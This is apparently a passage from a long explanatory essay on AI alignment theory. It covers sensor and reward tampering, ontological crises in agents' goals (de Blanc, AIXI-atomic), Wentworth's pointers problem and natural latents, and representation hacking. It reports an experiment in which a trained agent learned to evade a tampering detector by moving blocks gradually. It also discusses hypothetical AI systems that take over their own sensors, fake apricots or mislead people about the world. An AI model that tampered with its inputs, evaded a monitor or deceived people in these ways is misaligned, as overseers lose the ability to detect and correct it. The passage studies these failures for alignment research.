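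### Avoiding tampering or identifying the cause

Decoupled approval removes a reason to tamper, but it does not give the agent a goal about objects in the world. An agent can behave well because it has learned to leave its camera and reward button alone, or because it has learned that the reward was about an apricot. If a visitor swaps the apricot for a wax one, an agent whose goal is the apricot gets another, while an agent that has only learned not to tamper has no reason to act, because it did not make the swap.

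Avoiding tampering is easier to try with current methods. Designers could give the agent new actions in several stages, each adding an easier way to get the reward without delivering an apricot. A separate signal would mark those rewards as false. Designers could then turn the signal off, add more actions, and see whether the agent uses them to deliver apricots. Success would be encouraging but ambiguous because, as Cohen replied to a similar suggestion, the agent may only have learned to seek rewards that the signal does not mark.

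Taylor and colleagues sketch how an agent might identify the cause instead. Their agent should put a sandwich in a room. A person first places one there while the agent watches, and the agent's model assigns this situation a state $G$. The agent then values every other state $S$ by its closeness to $G$,

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ reduces a state to a short list of features. Everything depends on these features, because a printed picture of a sandwich has to come out far from $G$. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing features that help to predict future observations under many possible actions. The picture and the sandwich look the same now, but they would look different if the agent moved the camera.

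This works for the picture but fails for a complete delusion, in which the agent replaces its sensors' signals with a virtual world that responds to every action as a room with a sandwich would. The virtual world and the real room then lead to exactly the same observations. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the past as well. Just before entering the virtual world, the agent could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so that earlier state is far from $G$. If the features can change only slowly, the state just after entry must also be far from $G$. For example, if the earlier state is at a distance of 10 from $G$ and the features can move by at most 1 per step, the next state is at least 9 away.

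Nobody had formalised or tested this idea when it was proposed. A limit on each step also allows drift, since the features could reach $G$ after ten steps in the virtual world. But the proposal does identify the right kind of evidence. A person who puts on a headset knows that the scenery is false because they remember putting it on, and Hibbard's agent can discount a photograph for the same reason.

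### Whether more sensors help

Designers could also add sensors such as cameras, scales and alarms. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017 that the majority reading from five observation points is correct if at most two can be false. But that limit doesn't hold if the agent can reach all five, because it could then falsify more than two.

Adding sensors makes tampering harder. Suppose the reward depends on the majority of sensor readings, delivering an apricot takes 10 units of effort, and taking over a sensor takes 1. With five sensors, the agent needs to take over three, so tampering takes less effort than delivering the apricot. With 21, it needs to take over 11, so delivering the apricot is easier. But if a more capable agent can take over a sensor with half a unit of effort, taking over 11 takes only 5.5 units, and tampering is again easier. Sensors that share a weakness add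 even less protection, because one good wax apricot can fool every camera in the room. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will work for highly capable systems.

Uesato and colleagues tried one such addition, a network trained on examples to detect tampering. It detected all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent on ordinary reward, with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended an episode whenever the detector was more than 50% confident of tampering. The agent eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without ending the episode. It turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, instead of moving one straight to its final position. *REALab* (2020), which presents the simulated world used in these tests, points out that building in a reliable tampering meter would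 assume that human supervisors can always detect tampering if they try hard enough.

The same detector did help an agent that had no reason to evade it. Adding it to the training of the agent whose true reward was out of reach cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. Extra sensors should be even more useful to an agent like Hibbard's, which has a reason to keep them working because it chooses better when its estimate of the world is more accurate. But adding sensors does not produce such an agent, because the goal "make every sensor report an apricot" fits the training data as well as "put an apricot on the plate".

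## How goals keep their meaning when the agent's concepts change

Suppose designers manage to give an agent the goal of having an apricot on the plate, by tying its utility function to the variable in its world model that stands for an apricot. If the agent keeps learning, it may replace that model with a better one that has no such variable. The new model might describe the kitchen in terms of molecules, or in terms that no person chose. The agent then has to work out what in the new model corresponds to an apricot before it can pursue its goal.

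De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent has an ontological crisis when it changes its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new model's ontology. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include atoms, in which case the definition refers to nothing in it. A goal about observations would avoid the crisis, because the possible observations stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment.

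### Diamonds inside an unreadable model

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) turned the problem into a puzzle about how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a much clearer definition than something like human happiness. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures it by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

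One version of AIXI considers every program below a certain length and running time. Each program takes in the agent's actions and predicts the bits that will arrive from the agent's webcam. Designers know what these predictions mean, because the agent compares them with the webcam's signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. Even if a program contains a simulation of the world accurate down to the atom, they don't know the simulation's format or where in it to look for diamonds.

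No general rule can find diamonds in a program's model of the world, as a simple example shows. Two programs could make identical predictions, although one stores a 1 when there is a diamond in front of the webcam and the other stores a 0. A rule based on the stored number would be wrong about one of the programs. A rule based only on the predictions could find pictures of diamonds, but an agent whose goal was to see those pictures could take over its own webcam.

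Arbital also gives an extreme case in which a program might predict the webcam's output by simulating a whole universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation in it, and getting that civilisation to predict the bits. A utility function would then have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and locate its concept of diamond to measure the real diamond in the agent's surroundings. This would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much there was.

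### An agent that believes only in atoms

Designers could instead limit the agent to models that the designers can read. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. In every simulation, a carbon atom is represented as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that hits a simulated webcam into predicted webcam data.

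The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. Classical atoms don't behave that way, but they can make up a computer, and a computer can simulate anything. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. On this hypothesis, the diamonds that people wear are data in the computer's memory. Only diamonds in the universe around the computer count toward the agent's goal, so it tries to increase those. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do then.

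The agent is like someone who wrongly believes they are a brain in a vat, as in Putnam's thought experiment. The agent hasn't tampered with anything, and its predictions are correct, so checking them would never reveal the mistake.

One might hope that an agent whose goal no longer fits the world would simply stop. Arbital explains why it might not. Suppose we let the agent consider universes made of quarks and give them probability $p$, but its utility function assigns the same value $c$ to everything that could happen in them. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

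$$pc + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, \text{atoms}].$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it never affects the choice. Even if the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a universe of quarks, it chooses its actions based only on the 0.1% chance that it doesn't.

According to Arbital, the problem of keeping a goal's meaning will probably arise long before an agent discovers any physics beneath the quantum mechanics its designers already know. A realistic agent would model an aeroplane's wings as wings when it thinks about flight and as atoms when it thinks about chemistry. If its goal involved diamonds, it could lose track of that goal just by finding a more efficient way to represent them.

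When a diamond-making agent learns nuclear physics, the sensible response is to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Some cases also require a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which raises the same problem if it had learned that programmers are made of fundamental carbon atoms.

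### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

A map $\phi$ assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

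$$U_1 = U_0\,\phi.$$

A second map, $\psi$, goes from the old states to the new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, one can translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The best maps minimise the total mismatch

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

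where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. (The published formula has an extra matrix in both observation terms, which makes their dimensions inconsistent. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A search program found this map:

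| Old square | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the new ones are $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, and the agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end.

The fit isn't perfect, because a short corridor can't fully reproduce the behavior of a longer one. Moving right from the third of the five squares takes the agent to the fourth, but predicting this move through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 36% and the fifth about 50%.

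The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, its new utilities would be $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$, and it would go to the fourth square. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the new corridor, the third square is two steps from the left end, but the fourth is one step from the right. The map gives the fourth square the higher utility, although nothing in the original goal favoured counting from the right.

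De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires both models to have the same sensors, actuators and time steps. Different runs of the search often got stuck on different solutions, and the map above was the best of ten runs.

The method is also limited because it compares models only by what they predict. Suppose the old model has two states, "plate empty" and "apricot on the plate", and the new one adds wax apricots that the agent's sensors can't distinguish from real ones. The best map sends both the real-apricot and wax-apricot states to the old apricot state, so both get full utility. This preserves the goal as the old model expressed it, even though the designers wanted real fruit.

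### People who care about ghosts

The same problem arises between a person and an AI system trying to help. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own world models. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. They may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, even if they will never find out.

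An AI system that optimized people's estimates of these variables could do so by misleading people. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. People reject worlds where the news shows mass graves, so the system learns to prefer genocides that nobody reports. It should instead optimize the variables' actual values. But the variables belong to a person's model of the world, and some may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

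If the AI system uses the person's model, it may predict the world badly, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

If someone only occasionally lights a candle for the ghosts, leaving the ghosts out of the goal does little harm. But suppose a whole community explains its duties, from honesty to not killing relatives, as ways to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. An AI system that took this literally might conclude that every outcome is equally good, since no ghost is ever happy or unhappy. Or it might just convince people that the ghosts were content. It would do better to work out what the community would value if it learned the truth. However, the members might not trust their first reactions to the news and might want time to think. The AI system would then need to know which ways of changing their minds these people would endorse, as well as how to translate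 between the two models.

People's goals can survive such changes. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) discuss a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. They suggest that helping the poor began as a way to obey God and became rewarding in itself through association. People who had been honest for the ghosts' sake might stay honest for the same reason. This process preserves whatever people have practised, but an AI system can't learn from it which of their habits they would want to keep.

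Other latent variables are much more likely than ghosts to have counterparts in a different world model. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about other trees. Patterns like this help with prediction, which is a reason to include them in any good model.

### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which one agent's variable must also be present, in some form, in another's model. They assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent also has latent variables that fully explain the connection between the two parts. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

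- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other.

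Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is natural, it is a function of the other agent's latent variables, whatever they are. Both parts of the world carry the information in the natural variable, and the other agent's latent variables must include it because they explain everything the two parts have in common. The converse also holds. The other agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, since once $X_1$ is known, it provides no further information about $X_2$. A variable that can always be translated must therefore be computable from $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, from $X_2$ alone.

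The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{first agent}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{second agent}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For example, suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and at first considers every degree of bias equally likely. The second batch almost always reveals whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The batches are related only through the coin's bias, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

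This result helps de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two portions of the gas and explains the connection between them, it must contain almost all the information about their temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes using the same conditions to compare the inside of a neural network with a person's model of the world.

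### What the theorems don't guarantee

The theorems show that the new model contains the information, but they don't show where. The function that extracts it could be extremely complicated, so a diamond maximiser with an unreadable model might still be unable to find its goal in it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural variables.

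Many things people care about also fail the redundancy condition. Suppose an apricot is on the plate with a probability of one half, and two cameras each report correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One report leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The bound is $2 \times 0.47 = 0.94$ bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Taking many reports from each camera would remove the random errors. But if a wax apricot looks real in every picture, the pictures can at most share the variable "round orange thing", and only that variable is sure to survive translation.

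Another difficulty is that the theorems assume both agents make the same predictions. An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better, so the theorems apply only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted well. A small disagreement can also give the agents very different natural variables. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output matches the input, and the other that the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so about 50 bits of evidence could change either agent's mind. The first agent's natural variable is the entire message, while the second's is empty. Wentworth and Lorell later proved that a different choice of natural variables limits the disagreement, but the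 limit gets looser as the number of observed variables grows.

A commenter on the post asked whether this is a flaw, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers think about the whole brain. That seems right as a description of learning, but it means that a little evidence can cause an ontological crisis for an agent whose goal depends on the lost variable.

It is also unclear how many human values involve natural variables. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter there doubts that even "chair" qualifies, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. According to *elementary condensation*, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, condensation,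 also concludes that agents who divide up a body of data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. Neither theory explains what an agent should value once a concept turns out to have unclear edges, as "carbon" does with carbon-14.

### Concepts that drift and concepts an agent alters

When an agent changes its concepts to predict the world better, the effect of its goals can change too. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. For example, an agent told to protect pets might learn to class cows as pets and start protecting them too. They contrast this with representation hacking, in which an agent deliberately changes its representations so that its goals are easier to meet. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might decide to simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

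Representation hacking overlaps with input tampering: Herd and colleagues illustrate it with a virtual environment that gives the agent false signs of success. But an agent can do one without the other. An agent that holds a photograph of an apricot up to its camera to get a reward is tampering with its input, and may still know that the plate is empty. It hacks its representation if it instead broadens its concept of an apricot to include photographs. Its sensor readings can then be accurate, and it has met its goal by its own standards.

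Either drift or hacking may lead an agent to count photographs as apricots, so its behaviour alone may not reveal which has happened. One test would be to give two similar agents opposite goals, one to put apricots on plates and the other to clear them away. If the concept drifts because of what the agents learn, both should start counting photographs as apricots. If the agents alter it for convenience, only the first should, since a broader concept would give the second more to clear away.

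Experiments with language models suggest that a concept can shift even without further training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 that separates true answers from false ones. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, so that answers the researchers counted as false now fell on the true side. A conversation in which a chatbot came to call itself a god had the same effect, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction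 had a much weaker one.

The direction may never have stood for truth alone. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day", their first version of the direction also reversed, perhaps because it tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore included opposite-day examples when fitting the version they used for the conversations, but that version still reversed. They suggest that the model is playing a role the conversation calls for. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other studies in which models reorganise their concepts as a conversation or text goes on. None of this work shows a goal changing, but if designers defined a reward by such a direction, the reward's meaning could change during a conversation.

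Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one kind of change in an agent's goals makes another worse. If designers write the goals in advance and never let them change, the agent can't simply acquire new desires, but its goals may come to mean something else as its concepts change. If the agent can come to value new things by association, as people do, its goals are more likely to survive a change of concepts, as the former Christian's did. But its values may then spread from real bunnies to simulated ones, which can be made to resemble real ones in almost every way.

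Designers could make the agent judge any change to its concepts by its current concepts, much as some agents judge plans by their current reward function. An agent that values only real bunnies would then see no benefit in redefining "bunny". But the same rule would stop an agent that values carbon atoms as fundamental objects from accepting nuclei with six protons as a substitute. The rule works only if the agent can recognise when a new concept better describes the same thing, which is an unsolved problem called utility rebinding.

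### Good concepts in the service of a bad goal

Armstrong (2017), in *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, argues that even an agent with a badly grounded final goal will have well-grounded instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to the final one. Suppose its programmers define "human" badly, so that its final goal concerns something else, which Armstrong writes as "human*". The agent still needs an accurate concept of humans to get anything done among them. Similarly, if it built a second agent to protect it, it would give that agent a good understanding of the physical world and a way to cope with new physics. Designers might therefore be able to replace human* with the agent's own concept of a human, though Armstrong doesn't know how.

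The observation holds for many of the agents discussed so far, such as the one that has to know what apricots look like to fake one. Instrumental goals also survive changes of ontology more easily, because the agent can work them out again. If an agent wants to protect its camera from hammers and then learns that hammers are made of quarks, it can use its new model to work out what would break the camera, without translating its old concept of a hammer. It can't recover its final goal this way, because it didn't derive that goal from anything else.

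AIXI-atomic is an exception to Armstrong's observation. One reader of Armstrong's post asked how the agent got concepts good enough to build a well-grounded helper, and AIXI-atomic lacks such concepts. It can predict how a hammer would change its webcam signal, but it takes the hammer to be data in a giant computer. Its instrumental goals would include gaining influence over a nonexistent universe around that computer. Armstrong's observation therefore holds only if the agent's possible models include one that is roughly right about what the world contains.

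Replacing human* in the final goal with the agent's own concept of humans may not work for long. Designers would first have to find that concept in the agent's model. If they then copied it into the final goal, the agent would have no independent goal from which to derive the concept again, so the copy could become outdated when the agent's ontology next changed. Designers could instead tie the goal to whatever concept of humans the agent currently uses for planning. But planning requires only a concept that captures how people affect the agent's plans. An agent guarding its camera needs to know what might unplug the camera, and for that purpose it could group people with cleaning robots.
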